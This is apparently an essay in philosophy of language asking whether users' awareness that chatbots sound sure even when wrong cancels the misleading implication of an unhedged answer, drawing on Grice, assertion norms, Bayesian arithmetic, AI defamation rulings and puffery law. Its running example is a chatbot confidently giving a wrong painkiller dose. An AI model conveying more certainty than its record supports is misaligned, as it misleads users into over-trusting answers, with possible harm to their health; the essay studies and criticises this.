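# Whether widely known chatbot overconfidence cancels the misleading implication

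## What a confident answer from a chatbot implies

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often answer questions with plain statements, and wrong answers are often worded as confidently as right ones. Philosophers of language have studied for decades what a plain statement conveys beyond its literal content, and most of their findings apply to chatbots.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The chatbot replies that it is eight tablets in 24 hours, but the limit on the leaflet is six. The chatbot doesn't say "I think", cite a source or suggest checking the leaflet.

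The user may take three things from this reply:

- the figure itself, eight tablets;
- that the chatbot has grounds for the figure, such as a leaflet or a medical reference work;
- that the chatbot is sure of it.

The chatbot states only the figure. The user infers from the way it answers that it has grounds for the figure and is sure of it. A speaker can have either without the other. A pharmacist reading from a leaflet that may be out of date has grounds but is not sure, while a man repeating a rumour with total conviction is sure but has no grounds. *Knowledge and Certainty* (Stanley 2008) defines subjective certainty as the highest degree of confidence in a proposition's truth. The everyday word "sure" has a similar but slightly looser meaning.

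A *confident register* is a way of answering that sounds sure, either because it leaves out hedges or because it uses words like "definitely". *Implied confidence* is how much certainty an answer's manner suggests without stating it.

### Grice on what speakers leave unsaid

The standard account of how people convey more than they state comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In his best-known example, a driver tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his answer would be pointless if he thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, or at least may be. Grice (1975) named this kind of unstated content an *implicature* in *Logic and Conversation*.

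The driver's reasoning rests on what Grice called the Cooperative Principle, that people in a conversation contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. He placed more specific maxims under it. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and orderly (Manner). Under Quality, they should try to say what is true and not say what they believe is false. Quality also includes the rule that matters most for the painkiller: "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Grice compared Quality to baking with a friend, where someone who needs sugar for the cake does not expect to be handed salt.

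A hearer works out an implicature in steps. The speaker has said one thing, and nothing suggests that he has stopped cooperating. He could not be cooperating unless he also thought a second thing. He knows the hearer can see this and has done nothing to stop the hearer from concluding that he thinks it. So he has implicated the second thing.

The same reasoning applies to the dose. The user wants a safety limit. A source with only a hunch about the number would break the maxim of Quality by stating it flatly. A source with decent but shaky evidence could follow Quality by hedging, and would also need to hedge to follow Quantity, because a person about to swallow tablets needs to know about the doubt. The chatbot gave the number without a hedge, so if it is a cooperative source, it has good evidence and no doubt worth mentioning.

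Another of Grice's examples shows what cooperative people do when they lack the evidence for a precise answer. Two friends are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a third friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is vaguer than the plan requires, and the natural explanation is that he does not know the town and will not name one without evidence. In *De-maxim-izing Quality*, Gunlogson changes the story so that the man, knowing no more than before, answers "In Cannes". She argues that this reply is uncooperative, though relevant and precise, even if the friend happens to live in Cannes. A chatbot that states a dose without good grounds is uncooperative in the same way.

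Hearers can infer certainty from a missing hedge because hedges are common and easy to add. In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton surveys English hedges such as "I think", "I believe", "perhaps" and "reportedly", and observes that each signals a weaker position than the bare sentence would. A speaker can naturally say "Perhaps Amia went home early, but I don't know", whereas "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know she did" sounds odd. When a speaker could have hedged with one extra word and did not, the hearer has some reason to think that no hedge was needed.

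Emphatic words can make a speaker seem less confident. Grice considers a hearer who only wants to know whether something is true, and a speaker who volunteers that it is certain and gives a lot of evidence for it. The hearer may begin to doubt that the speaker is as certain as he claims. By that reasoning, "eight tablets" could imply more confidence than "definitely eight tablets, without any doubt".

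Grice was writing about people, who have thoughts and intentions. Whether a chatbot has either is an open question, but users don't need to settle it to infer that an answer given without hedging is well founded. They can make this inference about a chatbot's answer as they would about a person's, and be wrong in the same way. How often they do so is an empirical question.

### Implicature, or part of asserting?

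Philosophers disagree about whether "the speaker believes this" and "the speaker has grounds for this" are implicatures. Grice thought that the first was not. In a later passage that Gunlogson quotes, he argues that a speaker who makes a statement *expresses* the belief and commits himself to having it. To suppose that the speaker believes what he says is only to suppose that he is obeying the maxim of Quality.

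Gunlogson supports this with a test. Speakers can normally take back an implicature easily, as in "Most of the students were there, in fact they all were", which withdraws the suggestion that some stayed away. They can't take back the implication that they believe what they assert. "The cat is outside, though I don't believe that it is" might be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a problem known as Moore's paradox. Sander (2021) reaches a related conclusion in *The Myth of Epistemic Implicata*. He accepts that hearers infer things about what a speaker knows, and that these inferences look like implicatures. But he argues that many of them are only the thought that the speaker is following the maxims, which is too trivial to be an implicature.

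The main alternative holds that the inference comes from the act of asserting itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes several versions, including one on which a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it and a stronger one on which she represents herself as knowing it. Benton defends the stronger version and ties it to a rule that people should assert only what they know. Part of his evidence is how people ask questions. "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" request the same thing, and "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any statement, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing. The user with the painkiller could fairly ask the chatbot the same question.

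Other philosophers set a higher or lower standard for assertion. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, argues that the standard is certainty, so flatly stating the dose would be enough to present it as certain. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, argues that the norm people actually enforce on one another does not even require truth, so a false answer would not necessarily break it.

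The dispute matters here because speakers and contexts can remove an implicature, but it is less clear that they can remove part of what asserting is. Still, Gunlogson points out that the implication that the speaker believes what they say lapses entirely when the hearer understands that the speaker is telling a joke or a story, although nobody can withdraw it sentence by sentence. Nobody who hears a story about three men stranded on a desert island thinks the teller believes the men exist.

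Speakers also seem able to disclaim certainty more easily than belief. People say "The maximum is eight tablets, though I'm not completely certain," but not "The maximum is eight tablets, though I don't believe it is." Anyone who thinks assertion requires certainty will find the first sentence somewhat odd too, but much less odd than the second. Implied confidence is therefore enough like an implicature that it is worth asking what would cancel it.

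### Cancellation

An implicature is cancelled when something stops the words from conveying it. Grice described two kinds of cancellation. In *explicit* cancellation, the speaker adds words that take the implicature back. In *contextual* cancellation, the situation alone makes clear that the usual implicature is absent.

Walczak (2016), in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*, illustrates both explicit and contextual cancellation with the garage example. A passer-by who says "There is a garage round the corner. But it's closed" explicitly cancels the implication that the hearer can buy petrol there, without contradicting himself. The context cancels the same implication if the hearer has plenty of petrol and only wants to know where to find a garage.

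The chatbot could cancel its implied confidence explicitly by adding that it is unsure of the figure and that the user should check the leaflet. Contextual cancellation would require the situation to make clear that flat wording from this source is no sign of certainty. On Grice's account, any such background fact has to be available to both parties, and both have to know or assume that it is.

Walczak also insists that Grice's two tests are thought experiments. A linguist imagines an added clause, or a different setting, to find out what kind of content a sentence carries. The content passes if it can disappear in some imaginable setting. Passing does not show whether it has disappeared in the actual conversation. The implied confidence of "eight tablets" may be cancellable and still reach the user.

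Cancellation also differs from *discounting*, in which a hearer gives less weight to something the words still convey. For example, a buyer who makes some allowance for a seller's enthusiasm still understands the seller to be enthusiastic.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Whether a chatbot's implied confidence is accurate depends on its record. *Calibration* is the match between expressed confidence and how often the answers are right. Take ten questions about doses, and suppose that the chatbot puts its confidence at 90 percent each time. If nine answers are right, its confidence matches its record on this set. If only six are right, it shows *overconfidence*: it has expressed more certainty than its rate of correct answers supports, in this case by 30 percentage points. (Ten questions are too few for a serious test, since luck alone could move the score by one or two.)

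Calibration is different from accuracy. A chatbot that gets six answers in ten right and states 60 percent confidence every time is well calibrated, but it is wrong too often to rely on for advice about painkillers.

A chatbot's confident tone has no percentage attached, so measuring its calibration requires assigning one. Suppose users take a confident answer to mean the chatbot is about 95 percent sure, and 80 of 100 such answers are right. The tone then overstates the chatbot's reliability by about 15 points. If users take the same tone to mean 80 percent, the gap disappears without any change in the chatbot's answers.

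However, an average can hide differences between topics. Suppose 50 of those 100 questions concern common medicines and the chatbot gets 49 right, while the other 50 concern rare ones and it gets 31 right, for a total of 80. A user who reads every flat answer as 80 percent sure is correct about the chatbot overall, but too pessimistic about the common medicines (98 percent right) and too optimistic about the rare ones (62 percent right). Because the tone is the same for both, the user can't use it to tell which answers are more reliable.

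### Lying, misleading and failing to inform

A chatbot that confidently states a wrong dose could be at fault in several ways, and what a defence of it has to show depends on the kind of fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) presents the traditional definition of lying, which requires that the speaker make a statement to another person, believe it to be false, and intend the other person to believe it. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, however harmful. The chatbot's "eight tablets" would be a lie only if the chatbot in some sense believed the figure was wrong and intended the user to accept it, which nothing in the example suggests.

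A speaker can mislead someone without saying anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. If she does have to work but knows that she is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also allows that deception can be inadvertent, so a chatbot could mislead without intending anything.

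A chatbot that declines to discuss doses fails to inform the user, but it does not give the user a false figure. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, reports the common view that keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying generally wrong. Silence can still mislead, though. Ellin counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. So if a chatbot doesn't say how reliable its answer is, and the user concludes from the omission that the answer is reliable, the omission has misled the user. If the user forms no view about reliability, the chatbot has only failed to inform.

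A confident guess can mislead the user even when it is correct. If the chatbot in the example had still been guessing, in the same unhedged wording, but happened to say six, the correct figure, the user would have a true belief about the painkiller and a false one about how far to trust the chatbot. The user might then rely on that false belief when asking about the next medicine.

Suppose users come to expect chatbots to sound sure whether or not they are right. Does an answer like "eight tablets" then stop implying confidence, so that its tone can no longer mislead anyone, or does it still convey more certainty than the chatbot's record supports?

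## The argument that expected overconfidence conveys nothing

One answer is that the tone then stops implying anything. The argument for that answer goes like this:

1. Users expect chatbots to sound sure whether or not they are right.
2. A manner of speaking conveys confidence only so far as hearers take it to vary with the speaker's confidence.
3. So a chatbot's sure tone conveys no confidence to these users.
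4. What an answer doesn't convey can't mislead anyone.

If this is right, the tone of "eight tablets" does not mislead a user who knows how chatbots talk. Nobody seems to have defended this argument for chatbots in print, but companies have used a similar argument in court, and philosophers have made similar ones about philosophical debate and scientific papers.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about users and may be false, but if it is true, the main philosophical question is whether premise 2 is also true. For example, one colleague might say "I'm certain" only about things she has looked up, while another says it about everything, including things he half remembers. When she says she is certain that the train leaves at nine, the rest of the office can rely on it, but when he says the same, they learn only that he thinks it does, and nothing about how sure he is.

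The same goes for a missing hedge. If a chatbot would have said "eight tablets" in the same flat way when guessing, the missing "I think" is no evidence that it wasn't guessing.

The argument is a defense only of the tone. If a user reads "eight tablets" and believes it, they have a false belief about the dose, regardless of what part the tone played. Premises 1 to 4 are supposed to rule out a further false belief, about how much to trust the figure.

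### Versions from the courtroom

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The answer falsely accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company pointed to its disclaimers about ChatGPT's unreliability and suggested that the chatbot's outputs can never really be statements of fact, because they are "probabilistic".

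In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters could show neither fault nor damage. The court also held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output to state "actual facts" about Walters without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings about mistakes (ruling quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The ruling covers a narrow case. The accusation reached only one reader, who already knew ChatGPT's limitations and worked out that the accusation was false before acting on it (Tedone, 2026, *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*).

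Google had less success in Munich a year later. Its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, had connected two publishing companies with scams. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) translates part of Google's defence as the claim that users generally know "that information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted". The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) accepted that this might be true but still held Google responsible. The court reasoned that the overview was a complete statement with no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its claimed usefulness if everybody treated it as unreliable and had to check every link.

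That last point works well against Google but less well against the argument about tone. Google argued that readers know not to rely on the statement itself. Someone making the argument about tone can say that users may rely on the statement as much as the chatbot's record warrants, and need only ignore how sure it sounds. A chatbot that is right four times in five is still useful for many purposes, even if every answer sounds equally sure.

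A few days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the judges stressed that users understand such summaries draw on other people's websites. So courts sometimes let readers' expectations affect how they treat machine-generated text. But the expectation in the Berlin case was about where the information came from, and a reader who knows that can still think the summary sounds confident.

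### The arithmetic of a constant tone

Some simple probability shows what premise 2 gets right. A reader starts with some odds that an answer is correct and then notices how sure it sounds. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*:

new odds = old odds × (how often the source sounds sure when right ÷ how often it sounds sure when wrong)

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 percent of its answers right and always sounds sure. A reader who knows this record should put the odds that an answer is right at 4 to 1 before noticing the tone. The chatbot sounds sure in all of its right answers and all of its wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The reader remains 80 percent confident, which matches the chatbot's accuracy.

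A second reader treats the chatbot like a person who sounds sure in 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 3. A third reader has heard that chatbots sound too sure, so they halve the ratio to 1.5.

| How the reader treats the sure tone | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the answer is right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Discounts it by half | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
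| Treats it like a person's | 3 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |

The reader at 0.92 is 12 points too confident, entirely because of the chatbot's tone. This reader knows exactly how often the chatbot is wrong, and their only mistake is assuming that it sounds less sure when it is wrong. For premise 1 to hold, users must therefore know both that a source makes mistakes and that its tone is the same when it does.

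The reader at 0.86 would be right about an assistant that sounded sure in 90 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. But when a chatbot always sounds sure, a reader who only partly allows for its overconfidence is still a little too confident. In the table, the argument works only for the reader at 0.80.

Even that reader can go badly wrong on particular questions, as with the common and rare medicines earlier. Suppose a quarter of the questions are hard, and the chatbot gets half of those and 90 percent of the easier ones right. Overall, it gets 80 percent right. A reader who ignores the tone and gives every answer an 80 percent chance of being right is 10 points too low on the easier questions and 30 points too high on the hard ones.

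On the argument's own terms, the tone is not to blame for that 30-point error. The reader got 0.80 from the chatbot's general record and applied it to a question where the record is worse. A chatbot that hedged on hard questions would have given the reader some warning, so the constant tone is uninformative but not misleading. The user with the painkiller may not care much about the difference. If the drug is uncommon and the question is hard, that user will still trust the answer far more than it deserves, even after giving the tone no weight.

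### Philosophers and physicists who don't believe their conclusions

The argument would look more plausible if people already had practices in which shared expectations change what an unhedged statement conveys. Goldberg describes one in *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*. He thinks that disagreement in philosophy is often so widespread and persistent that no one can reasonably believe either side. Yet philosophers still state their views about free will or ethics without hedging, which looks insincere on the usual account of assertion.

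Goldberg's solution starts from Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence. He argues that how much evidence is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation and on what speaker and hearer mutually believe about it. Someone who tells a lost tourist that the Empire State Building is at 34th Street and Fifth Avenue needs to know that it is. A philosopher who defends a disputed theory to other philosophers needs only to regard it as defensible and be ready to defend it, because they all understand how hard it is to know the answers to such questions. Given that understanding, he writes, "none of the parties to a philosophical discussion should be misled" into thinking the others believe the views they argue for.

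Premise 3 depends on this kind of effect, in which the sentence is still unhedged but the audience infers less from it. If philosophers can come to hear "there is no free will" as "here is a view I can defend", chatbot users could come to hear "eight tablets" as "this is the best answer available, and such answers are right about four times in five".

But the comparison also weakens the argument. The philosophers' shared understanding reduces what a statement conveys but doesn't eliminate it. On Goldberg's account, someone who put forward a theory she thought indefensible would still be insincere. He also says that the standard rises when both sides know that the hearer has something practical to do and is relying on the speaker for information, so the speaker needs evidence good enough to make it reasonable to act. A person asking a chatbot how many tablets to take is much more like the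 tourist than the philosopher.

Scientific papers provide a second comparison. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that researchers may properly publish a conclusion that meets none of the three conditions in the title. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, whose careful experiments support a new hypothesis, although the existing literature, on balance, doesn't. She isn't convinced of the hypothesis but argues for it in a leading journal. Other researchers in her field read the paper with interest, and later work proves the hypothesis false. Dang and Bright think she behaved exactly as a scientist should.

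They also give a real example, the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together, though he knew that other experiments counted against this. In one letter to *Nature* he wrote that the proof for gamma rays carried with it, "almost surely", a corresponding proof for X-rays. But in a private letter of 1910 he called his theory the best model available for the time being and added, "I have no right to claim more." The theory was wrong, but the debate it started was useful. Bragg and his main critic, Charles Barkla, were producing X-rays of different energies, and physicists would not have found out how much that mattered if each had kept quiet until he was sure. Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for work that grew out of this research.

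Dang and Bright make an argument about scientists that, applied to chatbots, would be nearly the whole defence of chatbots. They say that a reader who understands the standards behind scientists' conclusions "can better adjust one's attitude to them", and that scientists don't need to change how they write.

But their argument covers only scientists writing for other scientists. They warn that confusing these claims with what scientists tell the public can lead to "disastrous misunderstandings", and they hold reports for policy-makers, such as those of the UN's climate panel, to a different standard. A layperson who read only specialist journals might conclude that scientists often report false things, without realising that advice to governments is different. Specialists learn in graduate school how far to trust a conclusion in their field, and they can look at the methods and the data.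 The user with the painkiller lacks this training and sees only a number.

Bragg's papers are also a poor match for a chatbot that always sounds the same. He often hedged or stated his claims as conditionals, so his readers had some variation in tone to judge by. The case for Zahra and Bragg rests on what science gains when researchers defend bold ideas before the evidence is in. A patient seems to gain nothing comparable from a bold guess about a dose.

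### The known liar

According to premise 2, a sure manner conveys nothing unless hearers expect it to vary with confidence. The main objection is that people can convey things that no one believes.

Suppose a man who has lied to his neighbours for years tells them that the bridge is closed. They don't believe him, but they know what he has claimed, and if the bridge turns out to be open they can count this as another lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an assertion as a speech act in which something is claimed to hold, and people can claim things without being believed. The man has presented himself as knowing about the bridge, and his neighbours' disbelief doesn't cancel that. On this view, a user who has learned to ignore a chatbot's tone is in the neighbours' position. The chatbot still comes across as sure, even though the user discounts its confidence.

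Goldberg's paper also contains a case of this kind, in a footnote that mentions speakers with an obvious interest in being believed. A hearer who accepts their word may be wrong to assume that they have followed the rule about adequate evidence, but the rule itself is unchanged. Among philosophers, the rule requires less, so a flat statement conveys less. The argument works only if chatbots resemble the philosophers, but they might instead resemble the speakers in the footnote.

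A reader who hears the chatbot as sure but gives that no weight ends up at 0.80, and so does a reader to whom the tone conveys nothing, so the arithmetic can't distinguish the two cases.

Walters's lawyers made a similar objection. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, they compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and passes the story on anyway. The comparison is effective against the claim that disclaimers stop ChatGPT from stating facts, but less so against the argument about tone, because the gossip explicitly cancels any implied confidence by admitting she doesn't know whether the story is true.

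A defender of premise 2 can reply that the liar, the man at the bridge, doesn't always sound sure. When he is unsure he says "I think the shop shuts at six", and when he wants his neighbours to believe him he drops the "I think". Because he could have hedged, the flat statement presents him as sure, even though they distrust him. The imagined chatbot has no unsure way of talking, so its sure tone has nothing to contrast with. It is more like a fuel gauge with its needle stuck on full. A driver who knows that the needle is stuck learns nothing from it about the tank, so she checks the mileage rather than reading "full" and making an allowance.

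I think that is the right reply for plain statements — but only for those.

Hearers infer confidence from a missing hedge by considering what this particular speaker would have said if in doubt, so the speaker's habits matter. But the meaning of a word like "definitely" comes from the language, so a man who says it about everything is still saying, each time, that the matter is beyond doubt. His hearers may learn to ignore the word, but then they are discounting what he said. The argument is therefore stronger for "eight tablets" than for "definitely eight tablets".

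The reply also requires the chatbot's tone to be constant. If a chatbot hedges some of its answers, users can compare them with the unhedged ones, which then start to imply confidence again. That implication may even be warranted, as with the assistant that sounds sure in 90 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. But a user who has noticed a few hedges could easily overestimate how well they track the mistakes, and put the probability that an unhedged answer is right nearer 0.92 than the warranted 0.86.

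Someone might avoid the dispute by denying that chatbots assert anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats their outputs as props in a kind of make-believe, literally meaningless but meaningful within the fiction. *Chatting with Bots* puts chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertors". Neither view gives much support to the argument about tone. Mallory wants to explain how people get real knowledge from chatbots, which he connects with how they learn from scientific instruments. A stuck fuel gauge asserts nothing, but a driver who doesn't know it is stuck can still run out of fuel by relying on it.

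### Private suspicion and common knowledge

The driver only needs to know about her own gauge. Conversation usually requires more, because hearers interpret a speaker partly by considering what the speaker expects them to understand.

A mechanic sounds certain about every diagnosis. One of her customers has noticed this, but she doesn't know that he has. When she tells him "It's the alternator", he takes her to be presenting herself as sure, and allows for her habit. Suppose she then overhears him joking about it to a friend. Both of them know about the habit, but he doesn't know she overheard, so he still takes her to be trying to sound sure and still makes the allowance. Once he has teased her about it to her face and she has laughed, "It's the alternator" can convey her best guess, because each can count on the other to take it that way.

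Philosophers call this last state *common knowledge*, meaning that both know about the habit, both know that the other knows, and so on. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) uses it to explain conventions: people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it too, and it is common knowledge among them that they do. Robert Stalnaker's work on conversation uses the related idea of *common ground*, the information that speaker and hearer take for granted and take each other to take for granted. Speakers rely on it when they choose their words, and hearers rely on it when they interpret them. A customer's private suspicion isn't part of the common ground, so it can change what he believes without changing what the mechanic has conveyed.

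Goldberg relies on a slightly more modest notion, *mutual belief*, from Kent Bach and Robert Harnish. A belief is mutual when speaker and hearer both hold it, each thinks the other is taking it into account, and each thinks the other expects this. Goldberg argues that when they share few such beliefs, the speaker can't tell what the hearer needs or how much will depend on the answer, so the standard for a flat statement returns to its default, knowledge.

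With a chatbot, it isn't obvious who would share the common knowledge with the user. The chatbot may have no beliefs about its users, but the company behind it does. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider the possibility that AI systems produce assertions on behalf of people. If a chatbot speaks for the company in roughly this way, the company and the user could have the required common knowledge. A prominent notice would be a natural way to create it, since the company knows that users see the notice and users know that the company put it there.

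But the notice would have to contain the right information. The disclaimers in the Walters case warned that ChatGPT's output might be mistaken. This is a *general warning*, one that tells users a system is sometimes wrong but not when. The reader at 0.92 already knows that and more. A notice that the chatbot sounds just as sure when it is wrong would help that reader.

Another problem is that a chatbot gives the same flat answer to everyone, while the mechanic can talk differently to a stranger than to the customer who has teased her. A chatbot's maker usually can't tell which users know that its tone is overconfident, and a user who does know can't be sure the maker is counting on that knowledge. Common knowledge is easiest to establish in small groups, such as a philosophy department, and chatbots have an enormous and mixed audience.

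A defender could give up the claim of cancellation and still keep part of the conclusion, because a user who privately knows that the tone means nothing and ignores it completely forms no false belief from it, whatever the company knows or intends. But this defends the tone only for individual readers who ignore it. It fails for the reader at 0.86, even though that reader also knows that chatbots sound too sure.

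## Human practices in which everyone is said to know better

People have long excused false or exaggerated statements by saying that nobody takes them at face value. The excuse works for only some practices, depending on what the audience knows and what it needs to find out.

### "Not at home"

William Paley, an English clergyman, gave an early version of the excuse in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He held that a lie is a broken promise, because anyone who speaks seriously to another person tacitly promises to tell the truth, knowing that the other expects it. Where nobody expects the truth, a falsehood breaks no promise and is not a lie. An old encyclopaedia article, *Lie*, repeats many of his examples, including fables, jokes, a prisoner's plea of not guilty, a lawyer's professed belief in his client's cause, and the compliments at the end of a letter. In such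 cases, Paley argued, "no confidence is destroyed, because none was reposed".

Paley also excused the servant who tells a caller that his master is "not at home" when the master is upstairs and doesn't want visitors. Polite callers knew that the phrase could mean he was out or was refusing visitors, so they learned nothing from it about where he was, just as a reader learns nothing from a tone that never changes. But they did learn whether he would see them, which was what they had come to find out. The user with the painkiller is worse off. If "eight tablets" means only "this is the best answer available", the user still needs to know how good that answer is and can't tell from the wording.

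Samuel Johnson would not let his servant tell callers he was "not at home" when he was in. According to his biographer, James Boswell, Johnson thought that a philosopher might recognise this as a form of words but that few servants would, and that a servant who lied for his master would soon lie for himself. Johnson was worried about the servant, but callers could misunderstand the phrase too. A foreigner who had never met the custom would believe that the master was out.

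James Henley Thornwell, a nineteenth-century American theologian, objected to Paley's talk of promises. He argued that a speaker makes a promise only by knowingly and voluntarily raising an expectation, whereas people expect the truth from one another whether or not anyone has promised it. If he is right, speakers can't excuse themselves by saying they never promised anything. An AI company could truthfully say that it never promised to match its chatbot's tone to its accuracy, and users could still expect the two to match and be misled. Paley's examples still hold, because in each of them people no longer expect the truth.

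### Bluffing and poker

The American writer Albert Carr applied the excuse to business as a whole. In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, he quoted the British statesman Henry Taylor's remark that falsehood "ceases to be falsehood" when all sides understand that nobody expects the truth. Carr thought this was as true of business as of poker, where it is "right and proper to bluff a friend" (a line collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). He argued that business has the ethics of a game and that the ethics of private life don't apply to it.

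A set of lecture notes, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. The factual claims are that business people routinely break ordinary moral rules, that many or most of them accept this, and that anyone who refuses is at a disadvantage. Even if these claims are true, they concern only people in business and don't establish what their customers, job applicants and small investors understand.

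Because of that gap, critics usually reply to Carr that many people affected by business never agreed to play. Poker players choose to play, and they know beforehand that the others will bluff. They also bluff only about their cards. Misstating what the chips are worth is cheating, so any player who needs a straight answer about the chips can get one. Kirkpatrick (2002) notes in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* that Carr's article nevertheless became a classic, reprinted in many business-ethics anthologies.

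Theology of Work, a Christian project on workplace ethics, accepts that bluffing does not unjustly deceive anyone when everyone knows the rules. It is less sure about a well-known bluff by Philippe Kahn, the founder of the software company Borland. In the early 1980s Kahn wanted an advertisement in *Byte* magazine but couldn't pay for it. He filled his office with people pretending to be busy staff and let the magazine's salesman see an advertising plan with *Byte* crossed out. The salesman, anxious not to lose the order, offered him credit.

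The salesman must have known that buyers often pretend to be less keen than they are. Knowing this didn't help him, because he still couldn't tell which parts of what he saw were pretence. If he had refused to believe anything in the office, he couldn't have done business with anyone.

A more ordinary bluff can deceive one listener and not another. Suppose a car dealer says that he can't go below £5,000. An experienced buyer takes this as an opening position and offers £4,500, while a first-time buyer believes him and pays the full £5,000. The dealer can truthfully say that everyone in the trade knows what he meant, but that doesn't include the first-time buyer.

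### What the law says about puffery

Advertisers talk to a mass audience, as chatbots do, and courts have had more than a century to decide what they can expect that audience to know. *Puffery* is the legal name for vague or exaggerated praise, such as a pizza chain's claim to have "better ingredients". It is usually lawful even when the advertiser has no evidence for it. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, quotes the American judge Learned Hand's explanation: "There are some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously."

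Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that is likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency generally doesn't pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Similarly, Article 5(3) of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects vulnerable groups of consumers but allows the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements or "statements which are not meant to be taken literally".

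The American rule doesn't protect an exaggeration merely because it is familiar. The FTC gives the example of a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The agency agreed that people use "miracle" loosely. But it concluded that, alongside the company's other gross exaggerations, the phrase would lead consumers to give "added credence" to the idea that this antenna was better than others. Consumers could therefore be misled without taking the phrase literally. A chatbot user could likewise dismiss "definitely" as an exaggeration and still come away slightly too confident, like the reader at 0.86.

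Other parts of the statement would also make trouble for a company that relied on the puffery rule to defend a chatbot's tone:

- If reasonable consumers take a claim in more than one way and one of those ways is false, the seller is liable for the false one.
- Fine print and pro forma disclaimers may not cure a misleading message.
- The FTC treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as important to consumers.

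The agency is more relaxed about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because the sellers depend on repeat customers. A shampoo buyer finds out within days whether the shampoo lathers, but a person who takes two tablets too many because of a chatbot's answer may never connect the damage with that answer.

Courts have usually assumed, without checking, that consumers ignore puffery. Tushnet thinks the doctrine is really about claims whose truth courts can't easily test, and that judges have mistaken this for a fact about consumers. Her example is the sugar company C&H, which the FTC ordered in 1977 not to call its sugar superior without evidence. In 1995 the company persuaded the agency to let it use slogans such as "C&H tastes best", because rivals were using similar ones and it was losing out. Tushnet points out that if C&H needed puffery to compete,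 then puffery was affecting what shoppers did.

In another case, a pasta maker called its product "America's Favorite Pasta". *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (Hoffman, 2006) describes a competitor's survey in which a substantial minority of consumers took this to mean that the brand was number one, or at least national. It was neither. The appeals court declined to let the survey settle the meaning, partly because advertisers could not predict what such surveys would find. That may be a good reason not to punish the company, but it doesn't support the idea that consumers knew better.

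### Whether consumers believe it

Researchers have tested that idea. In the first of the earlier studies that Hoffman reviews, Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll (1980) asked people about claims from nationally distributed commercials. On average, people believed 39.6 percent of the puffing claims, and 69 percent believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice". In a second study a year later, people believed puffery about as often as factual claims. For example, they believed "makes hair look terrific" roughly as often as "helps control dandruff".

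These numbers don't mean that advertisers deceived 40 percent of the audience, because a claim that people believe may be true. Head & Shoulders, for example, may well lather nicely. A better measure of possible deception is whether people infer specific facts that the advertisement only hints at. Rotfeld and Rotzoll found that people believed 11 percent of such implied claims, which for a national campaign could still mean millions of people.

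Perry Haan and Cal Berkey (2002) compared six kinds of puffery, from "best" down to purely subjective claims such as "There's a smile in every Hershey Bar". For each of the first five kinds, 39 to 41 percent of respondents found the claim believable or very believable, and 27 to 34 percent found it unbelievable or very unbelievable. Respondents did not share an understanding that the words meant nothing.

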